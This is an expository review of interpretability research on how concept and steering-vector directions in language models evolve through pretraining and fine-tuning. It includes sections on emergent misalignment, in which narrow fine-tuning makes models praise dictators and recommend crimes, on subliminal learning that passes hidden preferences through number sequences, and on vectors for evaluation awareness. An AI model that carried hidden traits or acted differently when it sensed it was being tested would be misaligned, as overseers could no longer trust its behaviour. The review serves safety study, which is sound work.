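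A better criterion is whether the two properties can vary independently, and whether the model uses the difference. For warmth and empathy, this means writing stories about people who are friendly but oblivious, or perceptive but cold. It also means testing what remains of one vector after removing the other. If both have length 1,

$$v_{\text{empathy}} = 0.943\,v_{\text{warmth}} + 0.333\,n,$$

where $n$ is orthogonal to warmth and also has length 1. If adding $n$ to the activations makes a character better at understanding other people without making them friendlier, and a random vector of the same length does not, then the model has two concepts, however small the angle between them.

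## How do concept directions change during the pretraining of language models?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can compute a concept's steering vector at each checkpoint to see how it changes.

Three quantities are easily confused here. The *self-cosine* is the cosine between a concept's vectors at two different checkpoints. The *between-concept cosine* is the cosine between two concepts' vectors at the same checkpoint. *Steerability* is how reliably adding a concept's vector changes the model's behaviour. It can be measured in the checkpoint the vector came from or, in a transfer test, in a later one.

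Suppose two concepts have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) at an early checkpoint. If training rotates both by 63 degrees within their common plane, each has a self-cosine (the cosine between its early and later vectors) of 0.45, and the between-concept cosine stays at 0. If training instead adds (0, 0, 2) to both, each self-cosine is again 0.45, but the between-concept cosine rises to 0.8. So a low self-cosine doesn't show whether concepts are converging. High self-cosines do limit how much the angle between two concepts can change. If each vector turns by at most 10 degrees, that angle changes by at most 20 degrees.

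Few studies measure all three quantities.

| Concepts and model | Self-cosine | Between-concept cosine | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four personality traits, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B | yes | only as a two-dimensional map | yes |
| Seven kinds of harm, OLMo-3-7B | yes | yes | transfer only |
| Six emotions, Crystal | yes | no | yes |
| 25 factual relations, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B | no | no | a related editing test |
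| 1,000 visual concepts, CLIP | for average activations, not differences | no | no |

### Personality traits

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of training text. A model that has only had pretraining doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they had it continue text about a character instead. For the evil trait, each prompt described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind, then began a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". A second model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only coherent ones that showed the intended character. The evil vector is the difference between the model's mean activations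 on the two kinds of text.

The first usable vectors appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. By then the evil vector was about as effective as it would ever be. At 21 billion tokens, the model continued a prompt about Alex's business competitors by saying he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, the model wrote that Alex killed them. Humour was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining. Random vectors of the same length and vectors computed after shuffling the labels had almost no effect.

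The 0.22% figure is when the model writes well enough for the method to work, so the representations may exist earlier. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say the traits appeared in that order because of how common and how simple each one is in the training text.

The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of 73 degrees. The cosine then rose steadily. The largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints came early, even though some early checkpoints were only 4 billion tokens apart and some late ones were more than a trillion apart.

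Early and late vectors may differ partly because each checkpoint generated its own text, and that text changed over training. For example, sadism became more common in the evil continuations, which would change the average activation even if the model still represented each kind of evil the same way. Giving every checkpoint identical text would remove this effect. Some early vectors are also noisier, because fewer continuations pass the filter at those checkpoints, and noise lowers their cosine with the final vector. If an early vector has a reliability of 0.5 and the final vector has no noise, a true cosine of 0.42 would be measured as about 0.30.

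A cosine of 0.3 also matters less than it may seem to, because vectors with low cosines can still have similar effects. At the end of pretraining, Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed three evil vectors, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet most of them also worked on the other kinds of prompt.

Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished Instruct model, the version trained to follow instructions, although later vectors had larger effects. If an early vector has the same length as the final one and a cosine of 0.3 to it, the early vector is the sum of 0.3 times the final vector and an orthogonal vector 0.95 times as long. If only the first part affected the trait, the early vector would have 30% of the final vector's effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training builds on directions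 formed in pretraining.

The same analysis of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, covered 15 checkpoints between 210 billion and 15 trillion tokens. Its vectors drifted less than OLMo-3's, which is unsurprising because Apertus's first public checkpoint comes later, at 1.4% of pretraining. But evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens barely steered the Apertus Instruct model. So a more stable direction doesn't guarantee better transfer, perhaps because later training changed how the Instruct model responds to it.

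To compare the traits, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which places vectors on a flat map while changing the distances between them as little as possible. The four traits start apart and follow separate paths. Evil and impolite move in parallel, which the researchers take as a hint that the model's representations of these two traits are intertwined. But two vectors can move in parallel without pointing in the same direction. Adding the same component to two vectors can also raise their cosine considerably without changing the distance between them, as in the example with (0, 0, 2). And a two-dimensional map can't preserve all the distances among dozens of vectors. The map is evidence that the traits do not merge, but it can't show whether the angles between them shrink.

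### Seven kinds of harm

Other researchers measured such angles directly in OLMo-3-7B at 39 checkpoints, from the random initial weights to the finished Instruct model. For each of seven kinds of harmful prompt, including violence, financial crime, hate speech and privacy violations, they averaged the layer-15 activations over 1,000 examples and subtracted the average for harmless prompts.

The seven vectors did not converge to a single direction. Violence, drugs, financial crime and non-violent crime formed a fairly tight cluster throughout training, privacy stayed well apart from them, and hate speech and discrimination lay in between. The angles between the vectors changed most within the first 100,000 steps, roughly 7% of pretraining, and changed little afterwards. Each vector continued to turn, though, and the cosine similarity between its versions at two checkpoints fell as the checkpoints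 got further apart.

The cluster was already visible at step 0, before any training. A network with random weights still gives different words different vectors, so prompts that use different words can be easy to separate. The researchers measured this separation with AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher along the vector than a random harmless one. At step 0, AUROC was close to 1. It fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm when they reworded the test prompts. It came close to the chance level of 0.5 only when the harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with the harmful content replaced.

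Some of the stable structure therefore probably reflects shared vocabulary and phrasing. Using the same harmless prompts to compute each direction also contributes, just as subtracting the same English words makes the English⇒French and English⇒German directions overlap.

### Why the vectors change together

The seven kinds of harm had almost identical patterns of self-cosines. Their average activations also moved most at the same few points in training, as did the average for harmless prompts. These results could come from the model learning about harm in general or from a movement of the whole activation space.

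Suppose that between two checkpoints every activation $h$ becomes $Qh$, where $Q$ is a rotation. Every steering vector then becomes $Qv$, so self-cosines can fall for all concepts at once. The inner products between concepts do not change, because

$$(Qv_i)^\top(Qv_j) = v_i^\top Q^\top Q\,v_j = v_i^\top v_j.$$

If all concept vectors rotated together during pretraining, later layers could rotate in the same way and compute the same outputs as before. The harmfulness vectors fit this pattern after the first 100,000 steps, because each vector's cosine similarity to its earlier versions falls while the angles between concepts stay nearly constant. But the training loss doesn't reward a pure rotation, so the vectors probably also change in other ways.

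The subtraction alone can also make the vectors change together. Each vector is $v_i = \mu_i - \mu_0$, where $\mu_i$ is the average for one kind of harm and $\mu_0$ is the average for harmless prompts. If only the harmless average moves, by $\delta$, all seven vectors change by $-\delta$, even if the model's representation of harm stays the same. This shift would usually change the angles between the vectors, unlike a shared rotation.

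One can test the first explanation by fitting a single rotation that maps an early checkpoint's activations to a later checkpoint's on the same ordinary text. If this rotation also maps the early harm vectors to the late ones, most of the change is not specific to harm. An unrelated contrast, such as past versus present tense, should also rotate at the same time.

In the transfer test, vectors from the earliest checkpoints did not reliably control the Instruct model's refusals, and adding them directly tended to make its output incoherent. Vectors from about step 100,000 onwards modestly changed how often the model refused requests. This seems late compared with the persona vectors, which worked after about 3,000 steps. But the researchers tested only six checkpoints, so the harm vectors may have become usable well before step 100,000. The researchers also measured refusal rather than harmfulness,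 which models represent separately.

### When does a concept become steerable?

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) found a much later onset for emotions. They took checkpoints of Crystal, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue so that it could respond sensibly. To get a vector for anger, they paired short scenarios that would make someone angry with scenarios for other emotions, subtracted the activations at the last token, and took the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most.

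Adding the anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when its effect rose sharply. The fear vector also began to work relatively early, while those for sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and had weaker effects. The model could write angry text on request well before the anger vector worked, so a model can be able to express an emotion without being steerable towards it.

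*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* follows checkpoints of another open model, Pythia-6.9B, and measures how well a linear probe can detect whether the surrounding text is true. A good probe score would not show that adding the probe's direction to the model's activations makes the model more truthful.

She and colleagues also measured self-cosines, and found that in layer 28 an emotion's vector changed abruptly near the checkpoint at which the emotion became steerable. Training may have reorganised the emotion's representation, but principal components can also jump when very little has changed. If the differences have a variance of 1.1 along one direction and 1.0 along another, and training reverses the two values, the first component turns by 90 degrees. Early in pretraining, the first component accounted for about as much variance as the next few, so the jump may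 mark the point at which the emotion overtook some other source of variation.

Later, the first principal component became increasingly dominant. This suggests indirectly that the individual differences were lining up, and none of these studies tracks within-concept alignment more directly. The result doesn't test Yang and colleagues' prediction that such alignment can peak and then decline, partly because differences pointing in opposite directions count toward the same principal component.

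The gap between 0.22% and 68% is too large to attribute to the concepts alone. The two studies also used different models, estimators and steering strengths. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled each vector to a fixed fraction of the typical activation length at the checkpoint they were steering, while She and colleagues used the same multiplier at every checkpoint. Activation lengths vary a lot during pretraining, so a fixed multiplier can be too weak at one checkpoint and too strong at another. Computing both kinds of vector on both models, with the same scaling, would show how much of the gap remains.

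### How often facts appear in the training data

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked why only some relations between facts are linear. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found that a linear approximation worked for over 80% of countries and their largest cities, but for less than 30% of stars and their constellations.

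The approximation is a map from the activation $s$ at the subject, such as "Miles Davis", to the final-layer activation $o$ from which the model predicts the answer, "trumpet":

$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

Merullo and colleagues estimated $W$ from eight examples of each relation by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect $o$. To test the map, they used it to edit a subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. The proportion of successful edits is the relation's *causality* score.

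This is a looser kind of linearity than within-concept alignment, because the step from subject to answer can vary between subjects. If $W$ is the identity matrix, the step is always $b$. But if $W$ is a rotation by 90 degrees and $b$ is zero, the map takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) to (0, −1). The steps are then (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which are exact opposites even though the relation is linear.

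Researchers tested 25 relations at eight checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, from 41 billion to about 2 trillion training tokens, and counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. A relation's average count correlated strongly with its causality score (0.82). The correlation was weaker for how often the subjects appeared (0.66) or how often the answers appeared (0.59).

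In OLMo-7B, the average causality score was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times or more. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The threshold didn't depend on how far pretraining had progressed. If a relation's pairs occur together 1,000 times in the first 41 billion tokens, OLMo-7B should already represent the relation linearly at the first checkpoint. A relation whose pairs occur together a twentieth as often would need about 820 billion tokens.

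Merullo and colleagues' results are good evidence that how often a model has seen a relation predicts when the relation becomes linear better than training time does. But they didn't vary the frequencies, and common relations may also be simpler or appear in more varied sentences. A direct test would train two models on texts that differ only in how often one relation appears. Lee and colleagues list no other empirical study of when representations are linear, so it is unclear whether similar thresholds exist for traits or emotions. Frequency could explain why evil became steerable before humour, but nobody has counted how often each appears in OLMo-3's training text.

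### Tracking directions without choosing the concepts first

To compute a steering vector, a researcher must choose a concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders instead learn a large set of features from the activations, with only a few active at a time. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, it is hard to follow a feature through training, because each autoencoder numbers its features differently and even two runs on the same activations find partly different features.

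*Crosscoders* avoid this by learning from several checkpoints at once. For a given token, feature $f$ has one strength $z_f$ shared by all the checkpoints, but a separate direction $D_f^{(t)}$ at each checkpoint $t$:

$$h^{(t)} \approx b^{(t)} + \sum_f z_f D_f^{(t)}.$$

The self-cosine compares $D_f$ at two checkpoints, and the between-concept cosine compares $D_f$ with $D_g$ at one checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses this method to track the direction and length of features through pretraining. Only the shape of the length curve is meaningful, because the fit does not change if a feature's strengths are multiplied by a constant and all its directions are divided by the same constant.

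*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares pairs and triplets of checkpoints. In Pythia, features for grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, replace early features that respond to particular tokens, such as one for the letters "ans" in words like "vans". A low self-cosine could therefore also mean that the same prompts activate different features at different stages of training.

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) describes the region a concept occupies as well as its direction. The method scales the activations of examples that contain the concept to length 1 and averages them to get the region's *axis*. The *span* is the largest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the axis and any example. The method also records the lengths of the shortest and longest activations before scaling. Tracking these quantities shows whether a concept moves, spreads out or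 contracts.

They applied this to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and tracked 1,000 visual concepts as it trained from scratch. The axes turned in all five layers they examined. In the last layer, the average span shrank from 0.61 to 0.28, so the angle between the axis and the farthest example fell from about 67 to 44 degrees. The concepts changed by similar amounts, as the harmfulness vectors did. When Tang and colleagues later studied reinforcement learning on other models, the changes were smaller and more local.

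The axis averages the examples with the concept but, unlike a steering vector, doesn't subtract the average of those without it. Every axis therefore includes the average activation over all images, which can give two unrelated concepts a high cosine similarity. If this overall average changes direction during training, every axis turns with it, which could explain why the drift was so uniform. The regions are also not very specific to their concepts. In two trained CLIP models, given equal numbers of images with and without a concept, only 53–55% of the images inside the concept's region contained it. Subtracting the average over all images before fitting the axis would make the measured drift easier to compare with that of a steering vector.

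## Does fine-tuning pull different concepts towards a common direction?

*Fine-tuning* trains a pretrained language model further on a much smaller set of examples, and it can change behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" refers to human values rather than angles. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course.

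One explanation is that insecure code, bad medical advice and hostility to humans share a direction in the model, so training that pushes activations along that direction for one subject will do the same for the others.

Researchers measure this direction in two ways. One is an ordinary steering vector, the average activation over misaligned answers minus the average over aligned ones, both from the same model. The other is a *fine-tuning shift*, the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the original model's on the same text. If fine-tuning adds one fixed vector to every activation, the shift equals that vector, but every steering vector stays the same because the added vector cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Two models can therefore have identical shifts even if no two concepts have moved closer together in either.

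### Similar directions from different training data

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned separately on different kinds of bad advice have similar misalignment directions. Removing one model's direction from a second model's activations made the second model less misaligned.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the shifts produced by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. The three shifts scored 0.90 on a similarity index, compared with 0.11 for random LoRA corrections and about 0.014 expected for random directions.

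A random correction is a weak baseline because it is untrained. All three datasets consist of advice, and training on *good* advice in the same format might also move activations in a common direction. But the behaviour also transfers between subjects. Training on the financial dataset raised the log-odds of misaligned over aligned answers to medical questions by 51, and training on the medical dataset raised the log-odds for financial questions by 11.

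A draft analysis of six fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B reached a different conclusion. Three of the models came from the same research group as Nadaf's and covered the same three subjects. The other three were a second medical model, a model trained on helpful answers full of profanity, and a model trained on openly malicious answers.

| Steering vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Medical against the second medical model | 0.85 |
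| Finance against sports | 0.75 |
| Profanity against malicious | 0.41 |
| Malicious against medical | −0.08 |
| Profanity against medical | −0.24 |

The analysis also groups the vectors by similarity, which implies cosines of roughly 0.2 or less between the medical vectors and those for finance and sports. Nadaf, by contrast, found the shifts for these three subjects almost parallel in Qwen, but the two studies used different models and measurements. The draft analysis chose layers by how well the vectors steered. If the vectors came from different layers, that alone could make the cosines low, as with the hint vectors in Gemma 3.

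Vectors with low cosine similarity still had overlapping effects. Vectors from the profanity and malicious models, added to the advice models, had 57–64% of their original effect on misalignment. Vectors from the advice models, added to the profanity and malicious models, had 12–15%. So different kinds of bad advice probably share a direction in some models, but the evidence doesn't support a single direction for every kind of bad behaviour.

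### The same attention heads

Similar directions could still come from different computations. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 16 attention heads per layer, separately on the same three kinds of advice. To find the heads responsible, they copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction.

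The same three of the 368 heads were among the top five in all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one head appearing in all three lists would be about one in a thousand. Haseeb and Tahir then had each model generate answers while they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The last column is an average over ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

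| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. A model given another model's outputs at these heads regained, on average, 59–119% of the preference for misaligned answers that its own heads had contributed.

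The generation test used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three directions from answers written by the medical model, which made them more likely to find the same heads each time. This shared text less easily explains the drop in misaligned answers, because each model generated those answers itself.

However, all three models started from the same weights. If a head already influenced the character of the original model's answers, any of the three training runs could have easily adjusted it. Shared heads are therefore consistent with a direction that existed before fine-tuning as well as one that fine-tuning created.

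### A direction that was already there

Nadaf contrasts two accounts of emergent misalignment. In the first, a pretrained model uses the same representation of the author's character for every subject. Bad code is evidence of a bad author, so training on it changes this representation and affects behaviour on every subject. The educational framing prevents this by giving an innocent reason for the code. In the second account, nothing links the subjects before fine-tuning. Training changes whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour.

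To look for an existing representation, Nadaf took the Qwen model from before this fine-tuning and had it write answers under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran each answer through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of these differences for each of four subjects, including code.

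The resulting four-dimensional *persona subspaces* overlap heavily between subjects. The average squared cosine between them is 0.51 (an angle of about 45 degrees), against 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style overlap even more (0.80), perhaps because formal language differs from casual language in much the same way whatever the subject. But the directions that the persona subspaces share lie mostly outside the style subspaces, with an overlap of 0.18.

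Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. In the opposite test, Nadaf added the persona direction to the original model with increasing strength. The rate rose from 0% to 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

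The second result is the better evidence for an existing direction. Every vector exists as a direction before training, so the claim is only meaningful if the later layers already respond to that direction in the relevant way, as they do in this model.

The removal experiment is less conclusive because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on. Nadaf's measure of this narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0, though it uses the same alignment scores as the main result, so the two falls aren't independent. The model may have lost the ability to represent a bad adviser, which would have left no narrow lesson to generalise. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model generated its answers, eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. Much of the fine-tuned model's misalignment may therefore depend on something else.

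Nadaf also tested the two accounts by spreading a fixed amount of bad data across four subjects. The mixture raised the probability of misaligned answers more than a merger of four separately trained corrections did, which favours a shared representation. But the sign reversed when Nadaf measured misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, and the rate of misaligned answers didn't reliably exceed the single-subject average.

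### Telling a new direction from an old one

Comparing fine-tuned models with each other can't show whether fine-tuning used an existing subspace or created something new, because the models could end up with similar directions either way. The most direct test would be to extract the subspace before fine-tuning and then measure how much of the models' shared shift lies inside it. In Qwen's 5,120 dimensions, a random shift would have, on average, less than 0.1% of its squared length in a given four-dimensional subspace. A share close to 100% would mean that fine-tuning used the existing subspace. If the share were small but the models still shifted in similar directions, fine-tuning would have added something new.

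One could also block the old subspace in a way that leaves the narrow task learnable. If broad misalignment then returned along another direction, this would suggest that fine-tuning favours the old direction without requiring it. Nadaf cites some evidence that models can switch directions in this way, from a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a penalty on a trait's direction during fine-tuning failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

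A direction that exists before training on the bad data may still not come from pretraining. Nadaf extracted the persona subspace from a model already trained as an assistant, and that training might have created the subspace. The subspace has a cosine of 0.57 with the direction that separates the assistant from other characters. Removing only the part orthogonal to the assistant direction still prevented all misalignment, so the effect isn't just damage to the assistant. The evil vectors from early OLMo-3 checkpoints could steer the finished Instruct model, which suggests that at least one related trait originates in pretraining. Repeating Nadaf's extraction on Qwen's base model would be a simple test of whether the persona subspace does too.

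### Fine-tuning can install an arbitrary direction

Training can also give meaning to a direction that previously had none in the model. The clearest examples come from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. A *teacher* model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A *student*, which is the same model without the instruction, trains on these numbers and comes to prefer owls too, although the numbers contain no reference to owls.

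Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced much of subliminal learning to one vector. The teacher's vector is its average activation with the instruction minus its average activation with a neutral one. The student's vector is the shift in its activations from fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily during training, but stayed at about 0.1 for students of a neutral teacher.

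Both vectors affect behaviour. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the preference. The rest may come from changes that a single vector doesn't capture, and Blank and colleagues don't claim a complete explanation.

They then dropped the instruction and steered the teacher directly, using random vectors as well as vectors for traits such as happiness and talking like a pirate. In every case the student's activations moved in the direction of the teacher's vector. The student's behaviour acquired a recognisable trait only if adding the vector to the original model produced that trait. For example, the vectors for frogs, giraffes, rabbits and raccoons didn't steer Qwen2.5-7B, and its students didn't learn to prefer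 those animals.

This is possible because a concept's steering vector also changes which numbers the teacher writes, in ways specific to that model. The student can best imitate those numbers by acquiring the same vector. In another model, steering towards the same concept affects the numbers differently, which would explain why subliminal learning mostly fails between different models.

The results with random vectors show that fine-tuning can move activations along a particular direction even when that direction doesn't correspond to an existing concept. They are also evidence against the idea that fine-tuning pulls everything towards one universal direction, because the direction the student acquires depends on its teacher. If models trained on different data end up with the same direction, the cause must be something the datasets share or the model they were all fine-tuned from.

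### Why early updates move many inputs together

A simple property of gradients could explain how a narrow dataset moves activations for many other inputs. Take one layer with the weight matrix $W$. For training input $x_i$, let the residual $r_i$ be the desired output minus the actual output $Wx_i$. With squared error, a step of gradient descent of size $\eta$ adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\sum_i r_i x_i^\top.$$

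Each term has rank one, which means that it turns any input into a multiple of $r_i$. The output for a new input $x$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta W\,x = \eta\sum_i (x_i\cdot x)\,r_i.$$

If every example has the same residual $r$, the whole update has rank one. It moves every input along $r$, a direction set by the target, by an amount that depends on the input's overlap with the training inputs.

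Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive updates of this form for the start of training in a simplified transformer block. In experiments on six reasoning tasks, they also froze four models and trained only one vector per layer, which they added to the activations as a fixed shift. Average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points below that of full fine-tuning, depending on the model.

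#### Two examples

To see what happens to *steering vectors*, start with $W$ equal to the identity matrix, so that the output equals the input. Let the vector for medical topics be (1, 0, 0) and the vector for financial topics (0, 1, 0). The two training inputs are a medical question, $x_1 = (1,0,0)$, and a financial question, $x_2 = (0,1,0)$. Both should now get reckless answers, which we represent by the same residual, $r = (0,0,1)$. One step with $\eta = 1$ gives

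$$\Delta W = r\,(x_1+x_2)^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The outputs now match both targets, so training stops. The medical vector has become (1, 0, 1) and the financial vector (0, 1, 1). Their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5 because training added the same recklessness component to both.

This convergence depends on the data. With unrelated residuals, such as (0, 0, 1, 0) for the medical question and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the financial one, the update has rank two and the vectors stay orthogonal. The vectors also stay the same if the training data include non-medical and non-financial questions with reckless answers. Once the model fits all of these examples, every activation has moved by $r$, so the shift cancels in the differences. A common residual is therefore not enough to align two concepts, because their presence in the training inputs must also correlate with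 the change that training makes.

#### From two examples to a language model

Some theorems cover networks somewhat closer to real ones. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the first layer's weights in a network with one hidden layer is approximately of rank one or two. One component depends on the residuals, and the other follows the direction along which the inputs vary most. The second component can dominate when that variation is large, so a common direction may reflect the inputs more than the target.

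*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) studies networks with many layers and no nonlinearities. It shows that the first gradient step adds a rank-one component, aligned with the target, to the matrix of similarities between inputs at every layer. The component's strength at layer $\ell$ is proportional to $\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)/6$, so it is 14 times as strong in the third layer as in the first.

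Both results concern networks that output a single number, so every example's error passes back through the same output weights. This makes a low rank almost inevitable. A language model has a separate error for each token in its vocabulary, so examples with different right answers can push the activations in different directions. The second theorem also covers only one training step, starting from random weights and in the limit of infinite width. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

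Nadaf's measurements show that the effect of the first training update can be a poor predictor of the final model's behavior. The first update on insecure code raised the preference for misaligned answers about 7% more than the first update on the same code with an educational framing, but an update on harmless chat raised it more than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. This is the reverse of the ordering Betley and colleagues had found.

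In another experiment, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the gradient of the matrices that write to the residual stream. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the removal. This contradicts the simplest version of the mechanism, in which training writes the common direction straight into the weights, because blocking updates along that direction should then have prevented misalignment. The weights probably change in other directions, which later layers turn into movement along the persona subspace, and a one-layer calculation can't capture this.

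The optimiser also affects whether the preference is transmitted. Blank and colleagues found that the gradient on the teacher's numbers has a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector. Plain gradient descent still failed to transmit the preference, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. Adam, which uses a separate step size for each weight, did transmit it. Blank and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this, and another group reports that plain gradient descent works with enough tuning.

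Most of these experiments also used LoRA, which forces the change to each weight matrix to have low rank, regardless of the gradient. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead, students still acquired steering vectors, though less consistently, and subliminal learning disappeared. Some of the reported convergence may therefore be specific to LoRA.

### Ordinary post-training

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant in stages, with data far broader than bad medical advice. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed one concept, whether the model is being tested, through these stages in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3. They computed the concept's vector from 16 pairs of prompts with openings such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

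The comparison covered the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, a version after preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the finished Think model, which also had reinforcement learning.

| Cosine between the concept's vectors | OLMo-3-7B | OLMo-3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against the later stages | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Later stages against one another | at least 0.998 | at least 0.998 |

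During supervised fine-tuning, the vector turned by 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger one, and by less than 4 degrees afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the model the format of a conversation, which may account for part of the initial turn.

These cosines compare one concept's vector with itself before and after each training stage, so they don't directly measure whether different concepts converge. But if other concepts' vectors are as stable as this one, the angle between any two of them changes by less than 8 degrees during preference training and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning would then be the only stage that could align them.

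Later training seems to change how strongly the model responds to a direction more than it changes the direction itself. Adding the vector made the OLMo models more likely to mention that they were being tested, and this effect grew with each stage even though the direction barely changed. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026), which uses a different steering method, also reports a correlation between post-training stage and steerability across seven OLMo-3 models.

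The best evidence on angles between concepts is still the study of seven kinds of harm, in which the angles changed little between the first part of pretraining and the finished Instruct model. But those seven concepts are closely related. A stronger test would measure the cosine between every pair in a broad set of concepts, such as the 1,036 from the story study, using the same text before and after each training stage. Running this test before and after fine-tuning on bad medical advice would show whether the concepts converge or all the activations just shift together.

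## What shape do representations have when concept directions are parallel or orthogonal?

Angles between steering vectors also determine how a model arranges whole combinations of concepts. Suppose that switching concept $i$ from 0 to 1 always adds the same vector $v_i$, whatever the values of the other concepts. If $z_0$ is the activation when every concept is 0, the activation for any combination $c$ is

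$$z_c = z_0 + \sum_i c_i v_i.$$

Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, but under this formula they all lie in a space of at most ten dimensions. In general, the $2^m$ combinations of $m$ concepts lie in a space of at most $m$ dimensions.

### Four words in a plane

With two concepts, the formula puts the four combinations at the corners of a parallelogram. The table shows three versions of the parallelogram and a fourth shape that doesn't follow the formula. The last column compares the average gender vector with the average royalty vector.

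| Figure | man | woman | king | queen | Cosine within gender | Cosine within royalty | Cosine between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, 2) | (5, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Rectangle | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Line | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trapezoid | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

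In the parallelogram, adding woman − man to king gives exactly queen. The figure is slanted because the two concepts overlap, so man and queen are 5.4 apart while woman and king are 3.6 apart. In the rectangle, both diagonals are 4.5 long. With more than two concepts, orthogonal vectors form a rectangular box. The squared distance between two combinations is then the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors for the concepts in which they differ.

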